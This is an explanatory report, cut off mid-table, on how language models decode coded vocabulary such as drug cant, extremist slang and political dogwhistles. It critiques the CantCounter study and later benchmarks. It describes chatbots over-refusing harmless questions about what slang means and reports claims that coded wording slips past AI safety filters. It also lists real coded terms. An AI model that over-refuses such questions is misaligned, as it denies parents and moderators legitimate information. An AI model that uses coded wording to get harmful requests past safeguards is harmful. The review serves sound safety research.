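# Whether language models can recognise harmful messages in coded vocabulary

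## What coded vocabulary is and what recognising it involves

Coded vocabulary consists of words and phrases, called coded terms, used with a hidden meaning that only some audiences recognise. Drug dealers, members of extremist forums and political speechwriters all use it. Many coded terms are everyday words that also have an innocent meaning.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, receive this vocabulary both in requests from users and in posts that platforms use them to sort or screen. A chatbot that misses the coded meaning of a request may help with something its developer wanted it to decline. A moderation system that misses it lets a hostile post through, while one that flags too much blocks people who used the word innocently.

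### Cant, euphemism, dogwhistle and algospeak

Cant is vocabulary a group uses to hide its meaning from outsiders. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Say Cant?*, note that criminal groups favour innocuous words for this. Other names for cant are argot, dark jargon and, for extremist groups, cryptolect. Slang is a looser category. Much of it shows who belongs to a group without hiding meaning, though drug slang often does both.

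A euphemism is a softer word or phrase for something unpleasant. Listeners understand what it means, as the speaker intends. For example, a listener who hears that someone has "passed away" knows at once that the person is dead.

A dogwhistle is a message that means one thing to the general public and another, often hostile, thing to an in-group. The term comes from opinion polling. In 1988, Richard Morin of the Washington Post wrote about a "Dog Whistle Effect", in which people answering a survey picked up something in a question that the pollsters had not noticed (Saul, 2018, *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*). People later used the term for politicians' deliberate double messages. One of Saul's examples is George W. Bush's 2003 State of the Union address, in which he spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness and faith of the American people. Most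 listeners heard stock patriotic phrasing, but fundamentalist Christians recognised a favourite phrase of their own that refers to the power of Christ.

Cant and dogwhistles differ in their intended audience. A dealer who uses cant is talking to insiders and would be content if nobody else heard. A politician who uses a dogwhistle also needs outsiders' votes, so the same sentence has to satisfy both groups. McCready (2020) points out in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology* that a dogwhistle has no use among insiders alone, because the speaker can talk plainly to them.

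Saul also separates overt dogwhistles, which send a message that insiders consciously understand, from covert ones, which work only while their targets are unaware of them. Her main example of the covert kind is a 1988 campaign advertisement for George H. W. Bush that showed the face of a Black man convicted of murder but never mentioned race. Tali Mendelberg's research, which Saul relies on, found that exposure to the advertisement made racially resentful voters more likely to favour Bush, and that this link weakened once Jesse Jackson publicly called it racist. In *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024), Saul renames the two kinds "overt code" and "covert effect" dogwhistles, which makes it clearer that only the overt kind contains a code. A covert dogwhistle affects its targets, but they could not report any second message, so there is nothing to decode in the usual sense.

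Algospeak is wording altered to get past automated moderation while remaining understandable to many readers. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) explains it using psychologist Herbert Clark's distinction between the people a speaker addresses and the bystanders who overhear, with a machine as the bystander. Unlike cant, which is meant to shut out other people, algospeak is meant to reach as many of them as possible. That aim limits how far a writer can go, because each further alteration makes the text harder for a filter to catch but also loses some readers. Fillies and colleagues call the point at which most readers can no longer follow the text the "Majority Understandable Modulation" point. Beyond it, algospeak becomes coded language that only people with the right background can read.

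### Two senses and a way out

Coded terms are hard to interpret partly because they have several meanings. "Blues" can mean a colour, a mood, a kind of music or the prescription opioid oxycodone. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* and add that such ambiguity is sometimes accidental but often a deliberate way to evade surveillance.

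A talk abstract from the Australian National University (ANU) separates "sense codes", whose generally known meaning gives cover, from "nonsense codes", which have no recognisable meaning to an outsider. Sense codes should be harder to notice, because a reader may wonder what an unfamiliar string of characters means but has no reason to question a word like "blues".

The other difficulty is deniability. When challenged, a speaker can claim the innocent meaning, and sometimes that is what they meant. Saul's clearest case is the number 88, which neo-Nazis use for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, but which on a sweatshirt may be the year the wearer left school. Even an expert may be unable to tell what a speaker meant. When a British politician was criticised for having defended a mural full of antisemitic imagery, Saul at first thought he must have recognised the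 imagery as antisemitic, but she became unsure after finding that many of her friends had not.

### Where the second meaning comes from

Linguists and philosophers disagree about what kind of meaning a dogwhistle carries, and the answer affects what a machine would have to learn to understand one. If the hidden sense were part of the word's ordinary meaning, a good enough dictionary would let the machine understand it.

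The philosopher Jason Stanley proposed something close to that in 2015, arguing that a word such as "welfare" carries a derogatory comment alongside its plain content, much as a slur does. McCready, presenting joint work with Robert Henderson, objects that nobody can know what a slur means without knowing that it is derogatory, but plenty of people know what "welfare" means and have never noticed a racial overtone. She adds a test from dialogue, in which someone who uses a slur for Germans and then claims to have nothing against Germans sounds incoherent. If someone remarks that a person is on welfare and a listener asks what they have against social programmes, they can answer "nothing" without sounding odd. An attitude that a speaker can coherently disown in this way is not part of the word's conventional meaning.

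Khoo (2017), in *Code words in political discourse*, also denies that code words such as "inner city" encode a hidden meaning. According to McCready's summary, Khoo holds that listeners supply the meaning from what they already believe, so someone who believes that inner-city neighbourhoods are African American neighbourhoods hears a claim about inner-city neighbourhoods as a claim about African American ones. This account explains deniability well but has trouble with synonyms. It implies that "downtown neighbourhoods" should have the same effect, but McCready observes that it does not, so the effect depends at least partly on the particular phrase.

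Saul considers another explanation for one of her cases, Bush's habit of declaring his opposition to the Dred Scott decision, the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. Anti-abortion campaigners often cite that ruling. Listeners may reason that everybody opposes it, so the remark is irrelevant and Bush must be hinting at abortion. Saul offers this only as one possibility, alongside a simpler one in which the phrase just reminds insiders of discussions they know. McCready objects that insiders would find the remark relevant, since that is how they talk about abortion, and that outsiders are the ones who would find it irrelevant and look for a hint.

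Henderson and McCready's own answer is that a dogwhistle works through what it reveals about the speaker. In Henderson and McCready, in *Signaling without Saying*, the hidden part is mainly social meaning, the kind of information an accent gives. A listener hears a message *m* and updates a belief about the speaker's persona *p*, the social identity the speaker projects:

P(*p* | *m*) ∝ P(*p*) × P(*m* | *p*)

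The last factor is how likely a person of that kind is to use that phrase, and listeners differ in what they believe about it. Suppose two listeners each think it 50% likely that a politician is an evangelical Christian. One has spent years in evangelical churches and believes that evangelicals use "wonder-working power" twenty times as often as other people. After the speech, that listener's estimate rises to about 95%. The other doesn't know that evangelicals use the phrase more than anyone else, so that listener's estimate stays at 50%.

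In McCready's model, the speaker adds up each listener's reaction, weighted by how strongly that listener believes in the persona. Suppose the churchgoer values an evangelical president at +1 and the other listener at −1. An open declaration of faith convinces both, and their reactions cancel out. After the coded phrase, the churchgoer's belief is 0.95 and the other listener's is 0.50, so the speaker gains 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. These illustrative figures leave out the speaker's own preferences, which the full model includes. The gain disappears once the second listener learns what the phrase signals.

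McCready calls this type an identifying dogwhistle. In an enriching dogwhistle, recognising the persona also changes the content of the message. When Representative Paul Ryan spoke in 2014 of a "tailspin of culture" in "our inner cities", some listeners heard a statement about city districts and others heard one about Black Americans. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, base their computational work on this account and conclude that the form of a dogwhistle is never enough to determine its meaning. A reader also needs to know who talks this way and about what. Language models train on large amounts of text by many kinds of people, so they might pick up such associations, but only for groups whose talk is in the training data.

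The theory rests on constructed dialogues and a few speeches. Insiders also do not always agree on the hidden sense. When Saul presented the Bush example in the United States, some Christians thought "the power of Christ" was exactly the right translation, while others said that this reading would make the sentence heretical. For some coded terms, therefore, there is no single correct answer against which to mark a model.

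### From noticing to responding

Recognising a coded message takes four steps: noticing that a term may be coded, decoding it, inferring what the speaker wants, and choosing a response. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I need some blues for Saturday. Where should I look?"

Noticing means realising that "blues" might have a meaning other than the obvious one. A model that doesn't notice this answers a request for "blues" with music recommendations, which suit a music fan but are useless, and therefore harmless, to someone looking for pills. A moderation system that makes the same mistake leaves a dealer's post online.

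Decoding means stating what the term means in a particular message. The model needs the information that "blues" can refer to oxycodone, and it must also disambiguate, that is, decide whether the word has its coded or its ordinary sense here. The message alone does not settle that, but an earlier line about hiring a guitarist or about a prescription that has run out would. A model can fail by getting the code wrong, for instance by calling blues a sedative, or by insisting that the word means oxycodone when the user has just described a party. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) split this work into three questions. They asked models whether a sentence contained a dogwhistle, then which words it was, then what it meant, and performance fell with each question. They tested disambiguation as a separate task.

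The model must then infer the speaker's purpose. If "blues" means oxycodone, the sentence most likely comes from someone who wants to buy some. But a parent might have found it on a teenager's phone and pasted it in to learn what it means. A model can decode the word correctly and still mistake the buyer for someone curious about slang, or the parent for a buyer.

The model then has to answer, ask a question, warn or refuse. If it has only the message to go on, briefly asking which blues the user means is little trouble. If the conversation has made the drug sense clear, a sensible reply declines to help find a seller, warns about pills from outside a pharmacy and perhaps suggests seeing a doctor. The most serious safety failure occurs when a model correctly identifies a request for illicit oxycodone and still suggests places to look. Flatly refusing the music fan is also a failure, though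 a less dangerous one. Many deployed systems also add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens the main model's prompts or answers. The two can disagree, so one may interpret the term correctly while the other lets it through.

### Scoring the reading and the response

For the reading steps, researchers mostly use three measures from the study of classifiers. For example, a model might be given 1,000 posts that contain the word "blues", 20 of which are about oxycodone. It flags 25 posts, and 15 of those are about the drug.

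Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly coded or harmful: 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of truly coded or harmful items that the model flags: 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, on a scale from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't earn a good score by flagging everything. A filter that flagged all 1,000 posts would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.02. The ordinary average of those is 0.51, but the F1 is about 0.04. Accuracy, the share of all posts that a model labels correctly, is less useful when the coded sense is rare, because a filter that flagged nothing here would be 98% accurate.

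A model's response needs its own measures. The refusal rate is the share of prompts the model declines to answer. The harm rate is the share of its answers that a person or another model scores as harmful. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) measured refusals and harmful content separately when it tested 17 open-source models with prompts about antisemitism and extremism.

The refusal rate and the harm rate cannot be calculated from each other. If a model gets 100 coded prompts, refuses 40 and answers 60, and the judge marks 15 answers as harmful, the refusal rate is 40% and the harm rate is 25%. A study that divides by all prompts instead would report a harm rate of 15%, so figures from different studies may not be comparable. Some of the remaining 45 answers may be careful warnings from a model that understood the request, and others may be unrelated answers, such as playlists, from a model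 that did not. A low harm rate can therefore come from good judgement or from incomprehension, and telling them apart requires a separate test of whether the model can decode the term.

Such measurements have led to three views of where the weakness lies. The first is that models miss coded meanings, so a harmful request in coded vocabulary gets past safeguards that would stop the same request in plain words. The second is that current models read coded terms well given enough context, and that poor results come largely from older models or from tests that show a word with little text around it. The third is that the weakness lies in how models respond, because a model may fully understand what the user is asking for and help anyway.

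## CantCounter and the case that models miss coded meanings

The view that models miss coded meanings draws on CantCounter, a set of almost 1.7 million test questions from a May 2024 preprint by Ji and colleagues. They used it to test chatbots from 2023, mainly the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, so their results come from systems several generations older than today's.

Ji and colleagues called their work the first comprehensive evaluation of how language models reason about cant. *Blow the Dog Whistle* (2021) had already introduced a dataset of Chinese cant for testing language models, and concluded that understanding cant takes common sense and world knowledge as well as language skill. Ji and colleagues extended this kind of testing to commercial chatbots and to subjects that those chatbots sometimes refuse to discuss.

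### How CantCounter makes its questions

Ji and colleagues collected 1,778 coded terms, which they call "cants", from government websites, forums such as Reddit and 4chan, the dark web and public datasets. The terms stand for 187 people, things or groups, which they call "entities". For example, "blues" is a cant for the entity oxycodone. The entities fall into five domains: politics, drugs, racism, weapons and LGBT topics. For the experiments, the researchers randomly picked 53 entities, with 692 cants between them, and checked them against public reference lists to make sure the terms were in wide use.

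The researchers then needed passages in which each cant could appear. They trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on text from each domain. They chose GPT-2 over stronger models because it is open and gave them more control over the training. The five copies generated short passages, or "scenes", about each entity, using its plain name. The researchers screened the output partly by hand and kept 101 scenes per entity.

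The next step replaced the plain name with a cant. In the oxycodone example, GPT-2 wrote a passage about oxycodone, "blues" replaced "oxycodone", and the chatbot had to work out what "blues" referred to. Doing this for every cant gave 692 × 101 = 69,892 passages. Combining three types of question, two kinds of prompt and four levels of clue turned each passage into 24 queries, for a total of 69,892 × 24 = 1,677,408.

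The question types differ in how freely the chatbot can answer. In a free-answer question, which Ji and colleagues call "abstractive", it gives the meaning in its own words, and the answer is scored by checking for keywords. In a yes/no question it can reply only "True" or "False". A multiple-choice question offers four options from the relevant domain, (A) to (D), and "I don't know" as (E).

Half of the prompts are zero-shot, meaning they contain only the instructions and the question. The other half are one-shot and also include one worked example. The clues are short hints about the entity. For a nickname of Donald Trump, the hints are "politician" and "United States", and a prompt may include neither, either one, or both.

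### What Ji and colleagues concluded

The main finding of the CantCounter study was that accuracy depended heavily on the type of question. ChatGPT-3.5 was right on 45.38% of multiple-choice questions, 31.71% of free-answer questions and 22.91% of yes/no questions. The researchers credited the higher multiple-choice score to the list of options, which lets a model rule out wrong answers, and to the chance to say "I don't know".

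Zero-shot prompts did better than one-shot prompts, at 52.13% against 47.87%. This was unexpected, since a worked example usually helps, but Ji and colleagues suggested that on sensitive topics an example may also introduce bias. Overall, clues raised the reported figure from 19.03% with no clue to 24.61% or 27.24% with one and 29.11% with both.

They then compared ChatGPT-3.5 with GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's New Bing and SparkDesk, a Chinese chatbot. They concluded that more recent models consistently avoid refusing to answer, though these models are more likely to refuse questions about racism than questions about LGBT topics. Their broadest claim is that cant can get past language models' filters.

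### Accuracies that add up to 100

The accuracies for the three question types add up to 100 (45.38 + 31.71 + 22.91), although accuracies on separate sets of questions have no reason to do so. The two figures for zero-shot and one-shot prompts also add up to 100 (52.13 + 47.87), and the four for clues add up to 99.99. Ji and colleagues give the same three groups of figures for each of the five domains, and all 18 groups, including the overall ones, sum to 100 within a hundredth of a point.

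The figures are most likely shares of all correct answers, so 45.38% would mean that multiple-choice questions made up 45.38% of the questions that ChatGPT-3.5 got right. This fits the way Ji and colleagues describe analysing their data. They compute a true accuracy for each cant by dividing the number of hits by the 101 scenes, but they also add up the raw hits for each question type and each level of clue. Dividing those sums by their total would produce a table like the published one.

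Shares rank the conditions in the same order as accuracy does, because every condition had the same number of queries, but they don't show how accurate the model was. A model with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 50% on the three question types would have shares of 45%, 30% and 25%. A model half as accurate, at 45%, 30% and 25%, would have the same shares.

Some of the conclusions therefore still hold as ratios. ChatGPT-3.5 was about twice as accurate on multiple choice as on yes/no questions (45.38 ÷ 22.91 = 1.98), and about one and a half times as accurate with both clues as with none (29.11 ÷ 19.03 = 1.53). The zero-shot lead is much smaller, at 1.09, and it reverses in politics and racism. Adding clues did not always help. On racism, prompts with only the second clue accounted for 37.50% of the correct answers, compared with 31.66% for prompts with both.

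These percentages can't be used to compare how much slang ChatGPT-3.5 knew in different domains. Free answers made up 50.89% of the correct answers for weapons and 21.16% of those for drugs, but these shares don't show which domain had more correct answers.

The ratios do limit how high the real accuracies could be. Even if ChatGPT-3.5 had got every multiple-choice question right, its accuracy on yes/no questions could have been no higher than 22.91 ÷ 45.38 = 50.5%. On drugs, its free-answer accuracy could have been no higher than 21.16 ÷ 56.43 = 37.5%, so it failed to give an accepted answer to more than 60% of those questions. This is firmer evidence than the headline percentages for the view that models miss coded meanings, although keyword scoring may have rejected some correct answers that were worded differently.

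The low yes/no score is harder to interpret. Ji and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT-3.5 often answered "False" where it had picked a wrong option or "I don't know" in the multiple-choice version. A yes/no question has no "I don't know" option, so the model has to pick an answer even when it is uncertain. The score therefore reflects both ChatGPT-3.5's knowledge and how it handled uncertainty.

### Forty-four questions per condition

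The comparison of five chatbots does contain absolute accuracies, which for ChatGPT-3.5 are 47.61% without an example and 45.52% with one. For the other four chatbots, every percentage is a multiple of 1/44, or about 2.27%. GPT-4's accuracy without an example is 27.27% (12/44), and its rate of "I don't know" answers is 70.45% (31/44). This implies that each of the four chatbots got 44 questions per condition. A total of 88 would also fit, but only if all 24 counts happened to be even.

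Converted to counts out of 44, the results look like this. The last column is the remainder, which presumably consists of wrong answers.

| Chatbot | Worked example | Correct | Refused | "I don't know" | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 12 | 0 | 31 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 22 | 0 | 15 | 7 |
| Bard | No | 21 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| Bard | Yes | 29 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| New Bing | No | 22 | 5 | 15 | 2 |
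| New Bing | Yes | 22 | 16 | 1 | 5 |
| SparkDesk | No | 13 | 20 | 4 | 7 |
| SparkDesk | Yes | 9 | 30 | 1 | 4 |

These are small numbers for a study with 1.7 million queries. At an accuracy of 50%, 44 questions give a 95% margin of error of about ±15 percentage points. The 44 questions also cannot be spread evenly across the five domains or the three question types, because 44 is not divisible by five or three. ChatGPT-3.5's percentages do not fit a total of 44, so it must have answered a different set of questions, and its results are not directly comparable with those of the other four models.

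GPT-4, the strongest model in the group, gave only 12 correct answers, but it answered "I don't know" 31 times and got just one of the other 13 questions wrong. With a worked example, it answered "I don't know" 15 times and gave 22 correct answers. If the 44 questions were the same both times, it attempted 16 more and got 10 more right, compared with about 4 from guessing among four options. The example showed GPT-4 how to answer but did not teach it what other terms mean, so it probably already knew some of the meanings it had first declined to give. Its 27% accuracy therefore reflects its caution more than its vocabulary.

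New Bing's answers suggest that "I don't know" and refusal were partly interchangeable. It got 22 questions right both with and without an example. With an example, its "I don't know" answers fell from 15 to 1 and its refusals rose from 5 to 16, so the total number of non-answers fell only slightly, from 20 to 17.

The conclusion that newer models avoid refusing is based on GPT-4 refusing none of 88 questions. ChatGPT-3.5 refused 4.66% of questions without an example and 1.63% with one. A model with those refusal rates would refuse none of 88 questions about 6% of the time. New Bing is also a counterexample. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing had been using GPT-4 for the previous five weeks (Fortune, 2023). If it was still using GPT-4 when Ji and colleagues tested it, the same underlying model refused nothing in one product and more than a third of the one-shot questions in another.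 That would suggest that the instructions and filters around a model, rather than its age, caused the difference.

Ji and colleagues also tried Anthropic's Claude and Baidu's ERNIE, but account suspensions kept both out of the comparison. They attributed the suspensions in Claude's case to its handling of sensitive content. The refusal figures therefore omit two of the strictest services. The claim about racism and LGBT topics cannot be checked against the two published tables, because neither breaks refusals down by domain.

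### What the scenes and answer options can show

A CantCounter scene is a passage about oxycodone with one word replaced by a cant. The rest of the text still describes the drug openly, which real dealers would avoid, so the meaning may be easier to guess than in a genuine message. But GPT-2 often writes clumsily, and the cant may not fit the sentence, which could make the meaning harder to guess. It is unclear which effect is larger.

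The number of queries also makes the evidence look larger than it is. All the cants for one entity reuse the same 101 scenes, so the test uses 53 × 101 = 5,353 original passages. Asking about one word in 101 scenes and 24 formats shows precisely how ChatGPT-3.5 handled that word, but for a conclusion about cant in general, the sample is 692 terms for 53 entities.

Some of those terms hide very little. Ji and colleagues checked their selection against reference sources that include a list of Donald Trump's nicknames and a database of racial slurs. Many people outside any particular group understand a politician's nickname, and a slur is usually meant to be understood. Checking terms against public lists also favours well-documented words, which are likely to occur in a model's training data and so would be an easier test than a term that dealers invented last month.

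CantCounter uses every term in its coded sense. A model that took "blues" to mean oxycodone wherever it appeared would score perfectly on that word but be useless for sorting real posts. The test therefore measures whether a model can decode a term, but not whether it can tell coded uses from ordinary ones, so it cannot measure precision. *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (Song, Jang and colleagues, 2025) used real sentences, 1,000 from drug-related Reddit forums and 1,000 from the forum of the dark-web market Silk Road. Annotators from a cybersecurity company had marked which words referred to drugs. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found about 79% of the drug terms in each set, but its precision was only 0.43 on Reddit and 0.39 on Silk Road. More than half of the words it flagged were not drug terms, so its main fault was flagging too many words rather than missing coded meanings.

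The multiple-choice questions also have a flaw. Ji and colleagues describe option (A) as the correct choice. If it was correct every time, a chatbot that tended to pick A would score well without knowing the answers. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measured this tendency in 20 models, including the version of ChatGPT-3.5 that Ji and colleagues used. Moving every correct answer in a general-knowledge exam to A lowered that version's accuracy slightly, from 67.2% to 65.3%, but raised the accuracy of Llama-30B, an open model from Meta, by 15 points.

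So the fixed position probably did not inflate ChatGPT-3.5's zero-shot results. This conclusion does not extend to GPT-4, Bard, New Bing and SparkDesk, which were not among the 20 models. Zheng and colleagues also found that worked examples can change which letter a model prefers. An example whose answer was (A) could explain part of GPT-4's increase from 12 correct answers to 22.

Later test-makers have been more careful about where they place correct answers. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of terms in medical records, spreads them evenly over five letters. Placement still matters with newer models, because *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some tend to avoid option D.

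### Explaining a term and assisting with harm

CantCounter's questions ask what a word means. A chatbot that says "blues" refers to oxycodone reveals nothing beyond what a public glossary of drug slang would, such as the one Ji and colleagues used to check their own terms. A parent, a teacher or a moderator might need the answer. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (Denitto and Savoldi, 2026) treats accurate explanations of queer slang as useful information for users. By that standard, New Bing's 16 refusals when given a worked example are failures to help.

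A chatbot should explain what "blues" means to anyone who asks, but refuse to help anyone buy them. A filter that reacts to drug names could do the opposite. It may block a multiple-choice question about drug slang because the options name drugs, but let through a buyer who asks where to find some blues, because that request names none. A high refusal rate on CantCounter therefore doesn't show that a chatbot is safe, and GPT-4 might have refused to help the buyer even though it refused none of the test's questions.

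To support the claim that cant gets past filters, a researcher would need to make the same harmful request with the plain name and with the cant, find that the chatbot refuses the coded version less often, and score the answers for harm. Ji and colleagues report neither this comparison nor harm scores. They count correct answers, refusals and "I don't know" answers to questions about meaning.

The paper also interprets refusals in two ways. It attributes SparkDesk's 20 and 30 refusals to filters that were possibly too strict, yet it ends by calling for effective safety filters. Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different requests. Strict filters get in the way when someone asks what a word means, but they protect people when someone asks for help with a crime.

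CantCounter is better evidence about decoding, which its questions are suited to test, but a wrong answer doesn't show where the model went wrong. *NewTerm* (2024) gives some idea, because it examined 135 failures by the same version of ChatGPT-3.5 on recently coined terms. Sometimes the model ignored the new term and answered from the rest of the question. When it had to fill a gap, it sometimes chose a familiar word that didn't fit. In other cases it took the term literally, reading "tall relative" as a tall family member. Cant made of everyday words is especially likely to be misread this way.

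### Missed meanings in newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of CantCounter on newer models, a reply to it or a revised version. Several later studies asked newer models similar questions, using real text instead of generated scenes.

Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, provide some of the best recent evidence that models still miss coded meanings. They chose 100 messages that looked hard to interpret from cybercrime-related Discord chats and asked two open-weight OpenAI models what each one meant. Three graduate students compared the answers with reference interpretations that a security expert had reviewed. The larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, matched the reference for 37 messages when given only the message, and for 58 when also given the 20 messages before it and the 20 after.

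Many of the errors arose when a coded expression also made sense literally. The model then explained the innocent meaning coherently but missed the one the group intended. Models also misread abbreviations known only to one community. In one chat, "djs" stood for the Australian department store David Jones, but the model thought it was related to discounts. Altered spellings were less of a problem, and the models sometimes understood them when they had enough context.

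The model's score of 58 out of 100 was far higher than that of human outsiders. Given the same 40 surrounding messages, three other graduate students matched the reference about 5 times in 100 on average. They reached about 63 only with the full channel history, web searches, dictionaries and help from a language model. They worked in Japanese on mostly unfamiliar slang, and native speakers might have done better. Still, the comparison suggests that a model can miss many coded meanings and yet understand more than most people who come across the same message. CantCounter has no human baseline, so it is unclear from its figures whether ChatGPT-3.5 was worse at this than an ordinary reader.

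Okatsu and colleagues deliberately picked hard messages, so the 58% does not show how well models handle coded messages in general. Newer models do much better on better-documented vocabulary. In a hand-checked sample, Denitto and Savoldi found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 defined 70% of queer terms correctly from the word alone, and all of them when given a sentence and a prompt that mentioned queer slang. Carpenter and colleagues likewise report that models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media. Extremist forums are harder for models. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Riabi and colleagues found that general-purpose models could not consistently detect or decode the language of two such forums.

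## How well models decode extremist slang and political dogwhistles

Mendelsohn and colleagues published the first large-scale computational study of dogwhistles in 2023. They compiled a glossary of 340 expressions, mostly from American politics, using academic papers, news stories, blogs and wikis. For each one they recorded the hidden meaning, the kind of speaker who uses it and a real example. They classed 193 as formal, meaning a mainstream politician might say them in a speech, and 147 as informal internet terms. Other researchers have since reused the glossary, including in the DOGBENCH test.

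### GPT-3 and the dogwhistle glossary

Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, what the terms mean. They tried 480 variants of the terms with 12 prompts each. Some prompts defined "dogwhistle", some asked what the term "secretly" means, and some did both or neither. Mendelsohn then checked all 5,760 answers by hand. The share that contained the hidden meaning depended heavily on the prompt:

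| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of "dogwhistle" | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-3 produced the hidden meaning of 80.3% of the dogwhistles at least once in twelve attempts. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, but the model had evidently learned most of the meanings in training. It rarely produced them unless the prompt hinted at a second sense, and a moderation system that scans ordinary posts gets no such hint.

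GPT-3 answered correctly 56.0% of the time for formal dogwhistles, but only 29.4% of the time for informal ones. By target group, its accuracy was 65.4% for Islamophobic terms, 53.2% for racist terms, 46.2% for antisemitic terms and 22.9% for transphobic terms. Its accuracy was highest for homophobic terms, at 73.7%, but the glossary has only six of those, compared with 73 transphobic ones.

Accuracy also varied with how a term relates to its target. When the dogwhistle was the name of a person or institution that stands for a group, 61.8% of answers were correct, compared with 26.1% for arbitrary labels, which give no clue to their meaning. GPT-3 also missed some subtle formal terms, such as the anti-abortion use of "Dred Scott".

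In a second experiment, Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 to produce dogwhistles. It produced 153 of the 340 in the glossary (45%), including 69.4% of the formal terms and 12.9% of the informal ones. On average, about two thirds of its frequent suggestions were genuine dogwhistles. Many of the rest were openly hostile statements rather than coded ones.

Mendelsohn and colleagues suspect that these differences reflect the training data. They suggest that GPT-3 may have learned the terms from posts by the groups that use them or from articles that expose them. A model that learned only from such articles would recognise only the terms that outsiders had already uncovered. Testing which explanation is right would take a controlled experiment on training data, which they left to others.

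"From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns" (2023) tested how coded wording affects Perspective, a Google service that scores text for toxicity. The test used 7,665 sentences, made by filling 237 hateful sentence templates with the ordinary name of a group, a slur or a dogwhistle. Perspective gave the dogwhistle versions the lowest average toxicity scores, and the pattern held for racist, antisemitic and transphobic terms.

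Some of that drop is reasonable, because a hostile sentence about "cosmopolitans" is less hateful if the word has its ordinary sense. But Perspective also scored slurs lower on average than plain group names, which suggests that it did not recognise some slurs as referring to people. Perspective is a widely used filter, but it is much smaller and simpler than a chatbot, so its weakness here is little evidence about language models.

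### Separating coded uses from ordinary ones

Mendelsohn and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could recognise dogwhistles in use by giving it five real passages. It identified both the term and its meaning in two of them, which contained "cosmopolitan elite" and "inner cities".

Kruk and colleagues ran a larger test with 100 sentences, half of which contained a dogwhistle. With a few worked examples in the prompt, Google's Gemini did best. Its accuracy was 86.7% at detecting whether a dogwhistle was present, 75.5% at identifying it and 73.5% at defining it. GPT-4 scored 86.6%, 71.1% and 67.0%. Sixty-two online crowdworkers, who chose their answers from a list, scored 66.8%, 49.0% and 47.3%.

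Those accuracies include the innocent sentences. Combining the published accuracy and F1 scores gives the approximate number of dogwhistles, out of 50, that each noticed, picked out and defined:

| | Noticed | Picked out | Defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 50 | 39 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 46 | 31 | 27 |
| Crowdworkers | 31 | 13 | 11 |

Gemini detected nearly every dogwhistle, but it also flagged about 13 of the 50 innocent sentences. GPT-4 often flagged a sentence as suspect but identified the wrong words or gave the wrong meaning. Both models did far better than the crowdworkers, who were members of the general public untrained in spotting coded speech.

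Kruk and colleagues then made the task easier by giving GPT-4 a dogwhistle, its coded sense and about ten sentences containing it, and asking which sentences used that sense. They repeated the question and kept only the labels that were the same every time. On 124 hand-labelled sentences, this raised the precision for coded uses to as much as 96.2%, but it lowered recall because they discarded every sentence that GPT-4 labelled inconsistently.

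Kruk and colleagues used this method to build a dataset called Silent Signals. A keyword search of Reddit comments and speeches in the US Congress had found more than seven million passages containing a term from the glossary. They sampled 100,000 of these, ran GPT-4 three times on each and kept 16,550 as coded. About 80% came from Reddit.

When they checked 400 of these by hand, the precision was 85.3%, well below the earlier figure. One likely reason is that coded uses are rarer in ordinary text than in a test set, so there are more innocent sentences to flag by mistake. Some errors came from the glossary, which lists "terrorist" as an Islamophobic dogwhistle, although some Reddit users applied the word to liberals. Counting such cases as correct raises the precision to 89.4%. Most of the remaining errors were passages whose writers referred to the coded sense without meaning to attack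 anyone, such as a congresswoman's warning about hostility to Muslims.

GPT-4 could sort real sentences fairly well once it had the definition, but example sentences helped it much less in working out a definition. Kruk and colleagues asked it to define 13 dogwhistles, first without examples and then with three to seven coded sentences for each. It got nine fully right both times. The sample is very small, but the result is plausible for famous dogwhistles, since a model's training data either covers them or doesn't.

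### The vocabulary of two extremist forums

De Kock and colleagues studied much less famous words. In work first published online in June 2025, they collected 19.4 million public posts, roughly half from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and half from Incels, a misogynist forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. They used a statistical method to pick out 3,050 words from each forum that seemed characteristic of its members. For each group, a doctoral researcher in sociology with expertise on that group then decided which words belonged to its language.

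The experts judged each word by whether seeing it somewhere neutral, such as Twitter, would make them more inclined to think the writer was a member of the community. This test covers more than coded terms, since it also includes the names of admired figures and insults borrowed from elsewhere. De Kock and colleagues observe that Incels vocabulary mostly signals membership, while Stormfront's is more heavily coded. In this report's terms, Stormfront's vocabulary is closer to cant and Incels vocabulary is closer to slang.

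The study covered seven open-weight models from 2024, which are well behind today's best. In the classification task, a model had to classify a given word as in-group language or not. In the retrieval task, it had to find the in-group words in a post. In the decoding task, it had to define a word that the prompt identified as in-group. Meta's Llama-3.3 70B got the best classification scores on both forums and wrote all the definitions for the decoding task.

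| | Stormfront | Incels |
|---|---|---|
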